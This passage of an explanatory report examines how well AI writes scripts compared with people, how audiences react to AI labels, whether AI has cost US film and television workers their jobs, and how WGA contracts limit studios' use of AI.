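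The human scripts averaged 9.75. Two general models that worked only from a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 6.95 and 6.69. The researchers, who mostly work for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, built a system that scored 8.06. It uses a fine-tuned model to expand an outline into prose, then a second model to turn the prose into a script. But their fine-tuned models scored no more than 5.13 when writing the script in one step. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't guarantee good writing, and its effect depends on the original model and on what the developers train it to do.

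Lei and colleagues also report that their system won 75% of direct comparisons with two other AI systems, which won 12.5% each. That result doesn't show that it outperformed screenwriters. The AI systems also started with outlines that the researchers had extracted from finished episodes, so people had already decided what should happen in each scene, which is a large part of a writer's job.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write short dramas, which people watch on their phones in brief episodes. They had the model rebuild professional episodes from outlines, compared its attempts with the originals and used the differences to write a library of rules. One rule tells the model to show emotion through an action, such as smashing a cup, instead of describing reddened eyes. Another tells it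 to cut to black straight after a shocking line. They did not retrain the model, which reads the relevant rules before writing.

Five readers then compared human and AI versions of 15 episodes. Of their 75 judgments, 47 favoured the human script, 21 favoured the AI script, and 7 were ties. In a separate set of 15 episodes without the rules, the human scripts had won 57 to 9, so the rules cut the human lead from 48 judgments to 26. Two of the five readers were co-authors of the paper, and they chose the human script over their own system's in 24 of their 30 judgments.

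The only professional screenwriter among the five preferred the AI version in nine of 15 episodes and the human version in four, and called two ties. A split of nine to four could easily be chance. She complained that some of the human scripts had too little happening or failed to hold the hook at the end. When readers preferred the human scripts, their most common complaint about the AI versions was the dialogue, which some found "too literary" or "not like real speech".

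Short dramas are also an unusually favourable test for AI. According to one of the rules, the form is "an emotion-delivery machine, not a work of storytelling art", and complex subtext doesn't work in it. The rule explicitly excludes feature films and long series. A model could become very good at short-drama scripts and still be no help in writing a film like *Schindler's List*.

There is less evidence about video. The public rankings that Seedance 2.0 and MAGI-2 have led compare AI clips only with other AI clips, so they don't show whether viewers would prefer any of these clips to footage from a film crew.

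### Better stories that are more alike

AI help can improve most of the stories in a group while making the group less varied. The best-known evidence is a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, who asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults and let some of them request plot ideas from an AI model. Access to as many as five ideas raised other people's ratings of the stories by about 8% for novelty and 9% for usefulness. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) notes in its review of the research that the least creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another.

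These two results are compatible because each story is rated on its own, whereas similarity is measured across the whole group. Suppose ten people write about a voyage at sea. Without help, three write dull stories and the other seven go in different directions. With help, all ten get ideas from the same model, and four accept its suggestion that the treasure chest contains a letter from the captain's father. The three dull stories improve, so the average rating rises, even though four stories now share the same idea. A reader may find the letter clever in one story but won't after seeing it in all four.

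Later researchers have mostly found the same pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a finding by Xu and colleagues that AI stories repeat plot elements from one attempt to the next, while people's plots rarely recur. It also cites evidence that larger models sometimes produce less varied output than smaller ones, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

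*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which combines the results of many experiments, found that working with AI made people's work more creative on average but could reduce the variety of their ideas. The creative gains differed greatly between experiments, and only the choice of AI model consistently helped explain the differences. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes countering any loss of variety by giving people AI partners with different characters. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (November 2026) criticised earlier research for testing only a few fixed combinations of tools, tasks and people, and examined which design choices preserve variety.

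When a writer uses AI also matters. Doshi and Hauser's writers received ideas at the start, when a suggestion can shape the whole story. A writer who has already plotted her episode and asks AI to shorten a speech should be much less likely to produce the same episode as everyone else.

In a writers' room, six people who ask the same chatbot for a twist may come back with the same one, but they will probably notice when they compare notes. Writers at rival studios don't compare notes, so the repetition may only become obvious when the shows come out. No single studio has much reason to prevent this, because each of them gets a better script and the loss of variety falls on viewers. Paul Feig's complaint that AI gives us back "our old ideas" therefore has some support, at least for large numbers of scripts. (Hollywood was also capable of releasing several similar films in the same year without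 any help from AI.)

### The same story with a different label

Researchers test whether people care who made something by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they believe about its author. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 such experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably eliminated the drop in ratings.

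*The authenticity penalty* puts the effect of the AI label at 0.24 standard deviations, or about a quarter of the usual spread in ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 57% of the time a reader who believes a person wrote the story would rate it higher than one who believes AI did, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Raj said in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the experiments do not address the quality of AI work, because the text stayed the same.

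Haoran Chu, a professor of public relations, used similar stories by a person and by ChatGPT, and varied the label as well as the real author. In a statement quoted in Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled AI generated*, he said people dislike a story they think is by AI, "whether it was or not". Readers in these experiments are reacting to who they believe wrote the story, so a false label can have the same effect as a true one.

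*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a smaller and more recent experiment, found no reliable effect of the author label among 254 people who read a story of about 200 words by Claude. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 when readers thought a person had written it and 4.52 when they thought AI had. That gap of about 4% is close to the penalty in the larger set of experiments, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance. Ratings were lowest, averaging 4.37, when there was no author line, which a simple dislike of AI doesn't explain.

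The label had a much clearer effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed that a human author had spent 148 minutes on it and that AI had spent 6. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, whatever its label, although this doesn't prove that perceived effort caused the enjoyment. If it did, a film company might reduce the penalty by showing audiences how much work people had done. In interviews for *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a small study of social media, viewers were also more accepting of AI when it helped someone with few resources make a film, or when they could see human effort in the result.

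In the experiment closest to cinema, *The reel deal?*, Crosby and McKenzie (2025) showed 500 people AI-generated film ideas, complete with a director and cast, and told half the participants that AI was responsible. According to ScreenHub's *Generative AI use won’t stop films from winning an Oscar*, the two groups gave similar answers about how much they expected to enjoy the films and how likely they were to watch them. But the pitches implied that human directors and actors would make the films, so people who accept an AI-generated idea may still object strongly to AI replacing the actors.

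### What people say and what they do

People may say they value human work but not act that way. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested this by asking 654 Americans to give up money or time for a story. They all started reading the same story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half of them that it came from ChatGPT, while the other half believed Brown had written it.

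The researchers stopped the story halfway through and asked each person how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A random draw then set the required amount, and only people who had offered at least that much could give it and read on. People had a reason to answer honestly, because they could miss an ending they wanted if they offered too little, or give more than it was worth to them if they offered too much.

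Readers who knew the story was AI-written rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest drops in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the amount they offered to pay for the ending differed by only 0.2 cents. They were also willing to do about as much typing and spent about as long reading the first half. Afterwards, 36.6% of all participants said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they found it more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. In this group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but did not significantly change what they would pay.

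This is good evidence that people may still buy a story they rate poorly, but the stakes were tiny. The participants were also already halfway through the story, and many people will finish a mystery they don't admire to find out who did it. Someone choosing a film hasn't started any of the options and can easily pick another.

The evidence from advertising is mixed. The research company MediaScience tested AI labels on video advertisements and found no significant difference in how much viewers liked the advertisements, remembered them or chose the brand, according to TV Technology's *Study*. But Mobilocard's *48% of ad buyers think viewers reject AI creative* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at New York University and Emory University in which AI-made visual advertisements drew up to 19% more clicks than those by human experts. Clicks fell by 31.5% when the advertisements disclosed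 that AI had made them. Perhaps this is because nobody needs to click on an advertisement, so even slight distaste is enough to stop them. If so, an AI label might put off people watching a film's trailer more than people who have already bought a ticket.

Film and television companies have also had complaints. At SXSW in March 2026, Daren Schillace, president of marketing at Fox Entertainment, said his team had posted AI-generated content without labelling it. According to DesignRush's *SXSW 2026* (2026), they had assumed that audiences would recognise it as AI, but people accused Fox of taking jobs from artists. "There were artists who actually made this," said Schillace, who regretted that his team had given no context.

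The people who complained to Fox were worried about jobs, and image quality doesn't seem to have been the issue. A label reading only "made with AI" might have made that worry worse, since it would have left out the artists. One creator in *Unspectacular Feed* described a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours, and thought a general label had overshadowed the rest of the animator's work. A credit listing what AI did and what people did would be fairer to everyone involved and might also protect the company better.

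Warner Bros. Discovery met a similar reaction in August 2026 after promoting its science fiction thriller *The End of Oak Street* with an advertisement from the makers of a podcast in which AI-animated dogs have conversations. TheWrap's *AI-Generated Ad for ‘The End of Oak Street’ Draws Backlash* describes the online response as significant. In both cases, people could see the AI and easily object. But online complaints come only from people who choose to complain, so they don't show how many people stopped watching Fox or skipped the film.

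Ticket sales avoid that problem, but they don't isolate the effect of AI. The respectable box office of *Young Washington* shows that AI-generated settings didn't keep everyone away. But nobody can know how the film would have done with conventional sets, or how many ticket buyers knew about the AI and went anyway for the story or for Ben Kingsley. Viewing figures for the Netflix titles that used generative AI would be even harder to interpret, because viewers who didn't notice the AI couldn't object to it.

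People may also be wrong about which works are AI-made. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people tend to credit unlabeled pictures they like to human artists, regardless of who or what made them. Someone who thinks he has never enjoyed AI art could therefore have enjoyed a lot of it without knowing. Ron Howard expects audiences to decide which AI films succeed, but studios have a reason not to tell them how a film was made, since disclosure seems to lower ratings a little. Fox's experience, however, is a reason for studios to disclose their use of AI before someone else does.

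### From 450 words to a film

A feature screenplay usually runs to about a hundred pages, and a season of television can be several times as long. The excerpts in the contest with trained writers were at most 450 words, and the story that Abel and Johnson used was under a thousand. A passage that short can show how well a writer handles language, but not whether a detail in the first episode pays off in the eighth or whether a character changes believably over ten hours. In 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that AI models could not yet balance plot, theme and quality over thousands of words, though they expected this to change.

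The tests also leave out much of the work done in a writers' room. In the prose contest and both script experiments, the AI worked from an account of what should happen. Television writers have to decide that, usually by arguing about it for weeks. They also rewrite when an actor leaves or a location becomes unavailable. An AI model might be good at this too, but comparing finished scenes doesn't test it.

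If Spielberg's remark about the soul is a claim about quality, its strongest form is that machine work always lacks something a good reader can detect. The evidence counts against that, because trained writers chose the fine-tuned excerpts 58% of the time. The more modest claim that people still write better scripts, and especially better dialogue, still stands. Sam Wheeler of the Writers Guild of America East asked whether AI would ever surprise us. The research on repeated plots gives him some support, although a plot that is common among AI stories can still surprise someone who has read only one of them.

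If Spielberg meant that it matters who made a work, these tests can't show whether he is right. The labelling experiments do show that many readers share that view, since they think less of a story when they believe no person wrote it. Some of the expert readers moved towards it after learning that they had preferred AI passages. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of these experts and found that the discovery shook their confidence in their own taste. Some began to define the purpose of writing more by its process and intention than by the quality of the result. A sceptic could say that they changed the definition because they had lost the contest, but they may always have cared about intention and never before needed to separate it from quality.

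Spielberg's objection to AI taking creative people's jobs doesn't depend on the quality of AI's work. Better AI scripts would still make the objection more pressing, because a studio has little reason to replace its writers with software whose scripts it can't use.

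## Has AI cost Hollywood workers their jobs?

Film and television production in the United States employs about a third fewer people than in 2022, but most of the loss came before AI could do much of their work. Researchers who compare occupations have found no large effect of AI on employment so far. But some workers say software has replaced a colleague, and most of the data end before the much better video models of 2026.

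### What Levi predicted, and by when

Levi has made forecasts about AI and jobs since 2023. During that year's strikes, he told fans in Chicago that even if the unions won great contracts, AI would be so good "a few years from now" that the fans couldn't tell the difference, TheWrap reported.

On a podcast around the start of 2025, Zachary Levi compared AI to the biblical flood and said, "t-minus two years from now, good luck finding any job," because the studios would have the technology, according to Fox News' *'Shazam!' star Zachary Levi compares AI to biblical disaster*. He hoped there would always be a niche for people who wanted to support human art.

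In mid-2025 Google released Veo 3, a video model that also generates dialogue and sound effects. Levi told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that experts in many fields expected every white-collar job to be gone within a year or two, and "certainly within five years". According to Blaze Media's *Actor WARNS Google's new AI could be the DEATH of Hollywood*, he also predicted that humanoid robots would then eliminate many blue-collar jobs. He used these estimates, which were other people's, to argue that everyone should be very concerned. In February 2026, the month ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, he asked for human-made work to remain an option. He made his "dire" forecast at SXSW in March.

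The 2023 forecast has partly come true, since a short clip from a good video model can now pass for real footage, though making a whole film that convincing is much harder. The podcast forecast, which comes due about now, is wrong if taken literally, because film and video production still employed about 185,000 Americans in February 2026. If Levi meant that looking for work would become miserable, he was right, but his claim that AI would be the cause is much harder to establish. The one-year version of the white-collar forecast has failed, while the five-year version runs until 2030. The SXSW forecast is too vague to test.

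Levi also has money at stake. Lonsdale's *Hollywood Star Zachary Levi on Speaking Out for Trump* describes Wyldwood as a $100 million studio project outside Austin, meant to revive great art and give artists a new kind of community. If audiences come to distrust AI-made films, a studio that promises human-made ones will have a selling point. Through the studio, he is also trying to build the niche he hopes will survive. But if he is right about how cheap AI films will become, a company that pays actors and crews will struggle to compete on price. His financial interest is a reason to check his forecasts, but it doesn't suggest he is insincere.

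### The employment figures

| | 2022 | 2025 | Latest figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US film and video production jobs | 280,100 | 193,300 | 185,200 (February) |
| Los Angeles County film and sound jobs | 149,900 | 101,100 | 97,400 (April) |
| Los Angeles shoot days on location | 36,792 | 19,694 | 14,003 (January to September) |

The national figures come from the monthly series in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), and the annual figures are full-year averages. Production employed an average of 243,700 people in 2019, before the pandemic. In 2025 it employed about a fifth fewer than that, and 31% fewer than in 2022. The February figure is preliminary.

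The annual figures for Los Angeles come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees*, and the April figure from the California Employment Development Department's *Los Angeles-Long Beach-Glendale Metropolitan Division* (2026). April's total was 2.2% lower than a year earlier, but it leaves out self-employed people, and the industry has many freelancers.

Filming in Los Angeles has fallen further than employment. The Washington Times (2026) gives the total shoot days for 2022 and 2025 from FilmLA, the non-profit that coordinates film permits there. A shoot day is a day on which one production films on location. The Los Angeles Mayor's Office (2026) celebrated 5,121 shoot days in the first quarter of 2026, up 10.7% on the previous quarter. But the count fell to 4,711 in the second quarter, according to *Film, Television Projects Falter but Tax Credits Bring in New Work* (2026),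 and to 4,171 in the third, according to *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026). The nine-month total is about 7% lower than a year before.

National employment was still falling in 2026, though far more slowly than in 2023. The wider film and sound industry, which includes cinemas, had 337,400 jobs in March, about 13,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026). Manfredi (2026) reports in *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* that the industry lost another 3,600 jobs that month.

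### The streaming boom and the strikes

Production employment has fallen since 2022 partly because an unusual boom ended. Streaming companies had competed to make new programmes, and employment reached 289,100 in October 2022, far above its 2019 level. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of AI and creative work in California, explains that subscriptions didn't cover the cost of these programmes, so the companies cut their budgets. A return to the 2019 average would account for about 36,000 of the 87,000 jobs lost between 2022 and 2025. The other 51,000 losses took employment below that average and need another explanation.

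In their 2026 book *Boom to Bust: How Streaming Broke Hollywood Workers*, the media scholars Miranda Banks and Kate Fortmueller argue that streaming had damaged film work before generative AI arrived. At a panel that October, Banks said AI had "crashed into an industry already fractured by the streaming gold rush", according to UCI School of Social Ecology's *Rewriting Hollywood's digital script*.

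Banks and Fortmueller are concerned with pay as well as the number of jobs. Streaming weakened the system of residuals, the payments writers and actors receive when a studio reuses their work. Residuals help people get through the months between jobs, so a writer who receives less may have to leave the industry after one bad year. A fairly small loss of work to AI could therefore do more harm now than in 2015.

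The strikes caused a deep but partly temporary fall. Production employment dropped from 249,600 in May 2023, when the writers went on strike, to 204,100 in October. It recovered to 232,800 by February 2024, then fell to 196,800 that November. The strikes had ended a year earlier, so they can't directly explain the second fall, but studios may have used the stoppage to decide which programmes they could do without.

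### Cheaper places to film

Productions also move to places with lower costs or tax breaks. Otis College puts Californian prices about 11% above the national average and housing costs more than 50% above it. California has responded with a larger tax credit for film and television. Productions that receive it filmed for 505 days in Los Angeles in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 242 a year before. The CBS drama *Tracker* moved there from British Columbia, and its showrunner said the credit had made the move possible.

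This is useful evidence about AI, because a tax credit can only bring a crew back to Los Angeles if the production still needs one. Filming of commercials, which don't qualify for the credit, fell by 15.9% in the same quarter. Advertisers' quick adoption of AI could help explain the fall, but one bad quarter is weak evidence. FilmLA's *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming* (2026) reports that commercials had risen by 35.5% in the first quarter compared with the one before.

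Production moving abroad cannot fully explain the decline in Los Angeles either. TheWrap's *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (2026) describes an "international backslide in production spending". If studios were only sending work overseas, other countries should have gained what Los Angeles lost.

### The cuts of November 2026

Hollywood's largest companies announced further cuts in the autumn. According to The Ankler's *Hollywood's $10B in Cuts Loom* (2026), Disney plans to save $3 billion by 2029, David Ellison wants $6 billion in savings at Skydance, and Netflix is cutting 6% of its workforce. The Ankler expects the industry to become "smaller, leaner and increasingly powered by AI".

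AI has some part in these plans. Disney's chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, is using it to speed up the work before and after filming. But The Ankler also reports that billions in content spending are moving to sport, live events, international programmes and technology. If a studio cancels a drama to pay for football, the drama's writers lose their jobs whether or not the studio uses AI. Mergers, such as Skydance's with Paramount in 2025, also eliminate jobs, because a merged company rarely keeps two departments that do the same work, such as finance.

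Executives who announce job cuts may have reasons to exaggerate the role of AI. Investors tend to prefer hearing that a company is becoming more efficient to hearing that it spent too much on programmes that few people watched. But executives also have a reason to play down AI, since a studio that says it is replacing people with software risks a dispute with unions and actors. Announcements are therefore weak evidence of why jobs were cut, and most of the November cuts have yet to appear in the employment figures.

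### What an AI effect would look like

The timing of the losses counts against AI as the main cause. Production employment fell by about 56,000 between October 2022 and January 2023, more than half of the total decline to February 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Monthly estimates are volatile, but annual averages for Los Angeles County show the same pattern, with about 40,000 film and sound jobs lost between 2022 and 2023 and fewer than 9,000 over the next two years.

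The Ankler has also published the opposite view, in an article that describes the loss of 41,000 film and television jobs in Los Angeles as "subtraction by machine". But the AI of 2023 couldn't do these workers' jobs. The best-known AI video of that year showed a badly distorted Will Smith eating spaghetti. From November 2024 to December 2025, while video models improved enormously, national production employment fell by only about 5%. This simple timeline can't rule out the possibility that AI prevented a recovery.

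A second test is whether each production employs fewer people, as it should if AI were replacing crews on a large scale. Between 2022 and 2025, shoot days in Los Angeles fell by 46% but film and sound jobs fell by only 33%, so jobs per shoot day rose by about a quarter. This suggests that AI has not replaced crews on a large scale, though the comparison is rough. Shoot days include student films and leave out work on studio stages, while the jobs include people who edit programmes filmed elsewhere.

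Counting jobs can also miss a loss of working time. The director Jon Erwin used AI to shoot *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-episode special, on one virtual stage in about a week with a crew of roughly 100, according to Hoodline's *Jon Erwin Says AI Can Save Hollywood Jobs in L.A* (2026). Suppose the same crew would have needed six weeks by traditional methods. All 100 people would still have a job, but each would earn one week's pay instead of six. Erwin argues that lower costs will bring production back to Los Angeles. That could happen, but the city would need six such productions to provide as much work as one traditional shoot.

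The cheapest AI productions leave almost no money to pay a crew. Moneywise reports that companies making short series for phones can produce a 30-minute show with AI for up to $3,000, while one with human actors would have cost up to $300,000. Many of these shows would probably not exist without AI, so the 99% saving overstates the work lost.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations

The best test compares occupations whose work AI can do with occupations whose work it can't. The end of the streaming boom should hurt both groups, so the difference between them gives a rough estimate of what AI has done:

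AI effect ≈ change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

If jobs for animators fell by 15% and jobs for camera crews by 12%, AI might account for the extra three percentage points. That inference only holds if jobs in both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. The method also fits film slightly awkwardly, because one person's software can remove another person's work. AI can do few of a carpenter's tasks, but she loses work when a director generates the set behind the actors. The comparison would then include her loss in the general slump and underestimate the effect of AI.

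Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, describes a study in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* that scores occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could perform or help with. Composers and music directors score about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, and producers and directors about 0.50. Actors score 0.18 and dancers 0.04.

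Between 2017 and 2024, earnings in the artistic occupations more exposed to AI followed a similar trend to earnings in the others. Employment grew more slowly in some highly exposed occupations in 2023, but the differences were modest. In a separate census survey that includes freelancers, artists in exposed occupations worked more hours from 2022 onwards. This is fairly good evidence that AI had not caused a collapse in creative work by 2024. However, the data don't cover the following two years, and they include artists in every industry, so the average could easily hide a loss confined to film.

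Otis College reached a similar result with three different measures of exposure. Since ChatGPT was released, the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI has gained jobs faster than the rest of the economy. Writers and artists have gained jobs, while actors and dancers have lost them. But the exposed group includes software developers, who have little to do with Hollywood, and "writers" includes many people who have never worked on a script.

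The researchers also used a shift-share analysis, which divides a change in employment into three parts:

change in California's creative jobs = national economy + industry trends + conditions in California

California lost about 114,000 creative jobs between late 2022 and 2025. Industry trends account for half of these losses, and conditions in the state account for the other 57,000. The losses due to state conditions were not concentrated in the industries most exposed to AI, so the researchers conclude that they were not caused by California firms adopting AI faster than firms elsewhere.

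That conclusion seems right, but it concerns only half of the loss. If AI had removed one job in twenty in every state, those losses would appear in the analysis as an industry trend, just like losses from the end of the streaming boom. The headline finding that AI "isn't responsible" for the shrinking creative economy is therefore a little too strong. The evidence supports the weaker claim that AI is not the main cause.

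Figures from outside these studies show that reality television had 463 shoot days in Los Angeles in the first quarter of 2026, less than half as many as a year earlier and 71% below its five-year average, the largest decline of any category FilmLA tracks. Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits*, reports that the loss of reality programmes also drove the second quarter's decline, while dramas, which employ more people, held up. Yet reality television is one of the categories AI is least able to make, since viewers presumably want to watch real people.

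The wider economy looks similar. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that unemployment has risen among the workers most exposed to AI, but no faster than among the least exposed. But it thinks AI may be partly responsible for a hard job market for recent graduates.

### Effects artists, editors and other trades

The studies cover particular film trades in much less detail, so the evidence there comes mostly from interviews and surveys. Otis College researchers interviewed more than 20 people in effects, editing, animation and software. AI was taking over tasks with an obvious right answer, such as removing a wire from a shot or logging footage, but nobody described it replacing an entire role. The owner of one effects company said that a well-known television production had 15 artists fixing the AI's output, and that their wages wiped out the savings.

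That production is a good reason to doubt claims of easy savings, but tools improve, and Otis College itself expects the cost of supervising AI to keep falling. The researchers also interviewed people who still worked in these fields. Effects artists who lost their jobs in 2024 and changed careers would have been much harder to find, and they might have given different accounts.

One editor in the study came close to saying that AI had replaced a worker. "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore," the editor said, adding that people had heard all about the great tools available instead. But the budget may have disappeared first, and the tools may only have made it easier to manage without an assistant. Another editor kept quiet about using AI for fear of looking expendable, and that kind of secrecy makes such job losses hard to measure.

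Assistant jobs also matter because people learn the trade in them. TheWrap's *Could AI Kill Off Hollywood's Talent Pipeline?* raises the same worry about other entry-level jobs. In that article, Brian Justie, an analyst at the UCLA Labor Center, said AI could accelerate the industry's "existing dynamics". Otis College had not seen entry-level jobs disappear on a large scale by early 2026. If they do disappear, the industry may not notice for years, until it runs short of experienced editors.

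In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), 61% of about 360 professional visual artists reported disruption to their employment or business. Concept artists are included only as part of this larger group, which covers illustrators and sculptors as well as people in film. Disruption can mean a lost job, a lower fee or a client who demands proof that a person made a drawing. One artist had begun recording the creation of most works to provide that proof. Artists whom AI has hurt may have been more likely to respond to the survey. Only 12% of respondents belonged to a union, though 38% worked in an industry that had one.

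The statistics contain little information about voice actors specifically. The exposure score of 0.18 covers actors in general, whose work depends on being physically present. A voice actor delivers a recording, which an AI voice model can also produce, so her exposure must be much higher. The score is also based on an index of what language models can do and takes little account of software that clones voices or generates faces. Actors as a group could therefore appear safe in a study while dubbing actors lose a great deal of work.

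Employment data for television writers have a similar problem. Total employment for writers has grown, but television writers' rooms could still have shrunk, because the total includes other jobs such as technical writing. A proper test would compare the number of writers on similar series before and after studios adopted AI. It would also have to account for shorter seasons, which reduce the number of writers regardless of AI.

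A second report by Otis College (2026) estimates that the number of creative professionals in California grew by 2.1% in 2025 and that most of the job losses were among support staff. But the 2.1% comes from a statistical forecast that combines several methods, so it is weaker evidence than the payroll counts. In Los Angeles County, where most of the state's film jobs are, employment in film, television and sound fell by 10% over the year to the third quarter of 2025.

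### The claim that AI has replaced 200,000 jobs

Breitbart has repeated a claim that AI has already replaced 200,000 jobs. The number almost certainly comes from a forecast in *Future Unscripted* (2024), a report by the research firm CVL Economics that the Animation Guild, a union of animation workers, hosts on its website. In November and December 2023, the firm surveyed 300 executives and managers in six American entertainment industries, including video games, radio and newspapers. Almost two-thirds expected generative AI to help consolidate or replace job titles in their division within three years. The firm combined the survey answers with estimates of how many tasks AI could affect, and forecast that AI would "disrupt" 203,800 jobs by 2026.

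Only 118,500 of those jobs were in film, television and animation. The firm counted a job as "disrupted" if AI would affect enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. If a studio merged two jobs into one, both might count.

JoBlo's *AI could cost 200,000+ jobs in Hollywood over next 3 years* turned a forecast of disruption across six industries into a possible loss of more than 200,000 jobs in Hollywood. In 2026 Moneywise was still writing that AI could eliminate that many by the end of the year, and Breitbart's version omits the "could".

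As a count of jobs already replaced in Hollywood, the figure is impossible to reconcile with the official statistics. American film and video production had 289,100 jobs at its peak, and it had lost about 104,000 of them by February 2026 from all causes together. Between the survey in December 2023 and February 2026 it lost about 43,000. Even if AI had caused every one of those losses, the total would be about a fifth of the number Breitbart repeated. (CVL Economics left out freelancers and thought the real effect would be larger, but that was also a forecast.)

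Three-quarters of the survey's respondents also said AI tools had already supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs in their division. Yet only a quarter of the businesses had an AI programme in place, and another 47% were still planning one or in the early stages. Staff may have been using AI informally, or managers may have credited it with cuts they would have made anyway. The responses were impressions given at the end of a year of strikes and layoffs, not a count of lost jobs.

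About a third of the executives expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modellers, a quarter named compositors, and 15% named storyboard artists and animators. These expectations matter because executives decide whom to hire, so they can partly make their own predictions come true.

### Hiring for AI, and training it

Studios are also creating jobs that involve AI. At the end of June 2026, the *Los Angeles Times* found that almost 30 of about 250 vacancies at the major studios were related to AI, according to *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (Bahamonde, 2026). Disney, Netflix and Amazon wanted people to bring AI into creative work such as effects, animation, sound and dubbing. Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony were more interested in marketing, distribution and audience analysis.

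Those 30 jobs are about one vacancy in eight, a small number but a large share for an industry whose leaders say AI will stay in the background. Studios advertise mainly for permanent staff, while productions hire most crew members for one project at a time, often through people they know. An unemployed set decorator is unlikely to get one of these jobs. The count therefore indicates where studios are investing, but it doesn't measure how many people AI has displaced.

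Priyadarshini (2026), in *As Hollywood jobs dry up, workers are quietly training AI models*, reports that Hollywood writers, editors and executives are taking temporary work training AI to make ends meet, with unstable pay and chaotic conditions. They typically grade a model's answers or write better ones for it to learn from. A screenwriter who corrects a chatbot's dialogue may be helping to build a competitor, but if she refuses, the AI company can probably find another screenwriter who needs the money.

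## What stops a studio from replacing a writer or an actor with AI?

No U.S. federal law forbids a studio from using AI to generate a script or a performance, but union contracts make it more expensive and copyright law limits what the studio owns afterwards. The contracts protect people the studio has already hired much more than people it never hires. If a writer revises an AI draft, the studio must pay and credit her as the first writer. It must also usually pay an actor for scenes in which her digital replica takes her place.

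### The rules for writers

The WGA won its main rules on AI in the contract that ended the 2023 strike. Its members ratified a new contract on 24 April 2026, with 90.38% in favour. According to the WGA's summary, the new contract keeps all the 2023 protections and runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030.

WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the guild's eastern branch, explains that under the 2023 rules AI is not a writer and nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for the outlines, scripts and other writing that studios pay for. A company can't require a writer to use AI, but she may choose to if the company agrees and she follows its policies. The company must tell her if AI wrote any of the text it gives her.

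Under a more technical rule, unpublished AI text counts as neither source material nor assigned material. Source material is the novel, play or article a film is based on. A writer who adapts it may get a lesser credit than one who invents the story, and may lose separated rights, which can include the right to publish a book of the story and payment for sequels. Assigned material is anything a studio gives a writer to start from, and it can lower the writer's minimum fee. Without this rule, a studio could quickly generate a bad screenplay and hire a professional to "rewrite" it for less money and less credit.

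The 2023 contract also set a minimum number of writers for most television series, which may do more to prevent replacement than the AI clauses. A studio must normally employ at least three writers on a season of up to six episodes, five on seven to twelve, and six on thirteen or more, unless one person writes every episode. AI doesn't count toward these minimums. Spielberg's imaginary writers' room had six people and a computer as the seventh member. On a season of thirteen or more episodes, the contract would normally require six human writers, so a studio could still use a computer in place of a seventh.

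### Licensing scripts to AI companies

The only new AI clause in the writers' 2026 contract concerns training. Press accounts of it conflict. Under the text published by the WGA (2026), a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to an outside company, for payment, to train a commercially available AI system that the public can use to create new material. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any".

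The clause doesn't forbid the licence, require the writers' consent or guarantee them a share of the fee. It also doesn't cover several kinds of training. A studio that trains a private model on its own scripts doesn't have to notify the guild, because it grants no licence. It also doesn't have to give notice when it licenses scripts to a sister company, which could matter at Amazon MGM Studios, whose parent company develops AI.

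The clause may not cover finished films. It mentions only literary material, while the WGA's summary also includes "the produced projects based on those scripts". The summary says the full text controls if the two differ, so a studio that licensed its films to the maker of a video model might dispute whether it had to tell the guild.

The guild can also ask each company to meet at least twice a year about its current and planned uses of generative AI. It has reserved the right to argue that training on writers' work breaks the contract or the law.

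### A hypothetical case: the generated draft

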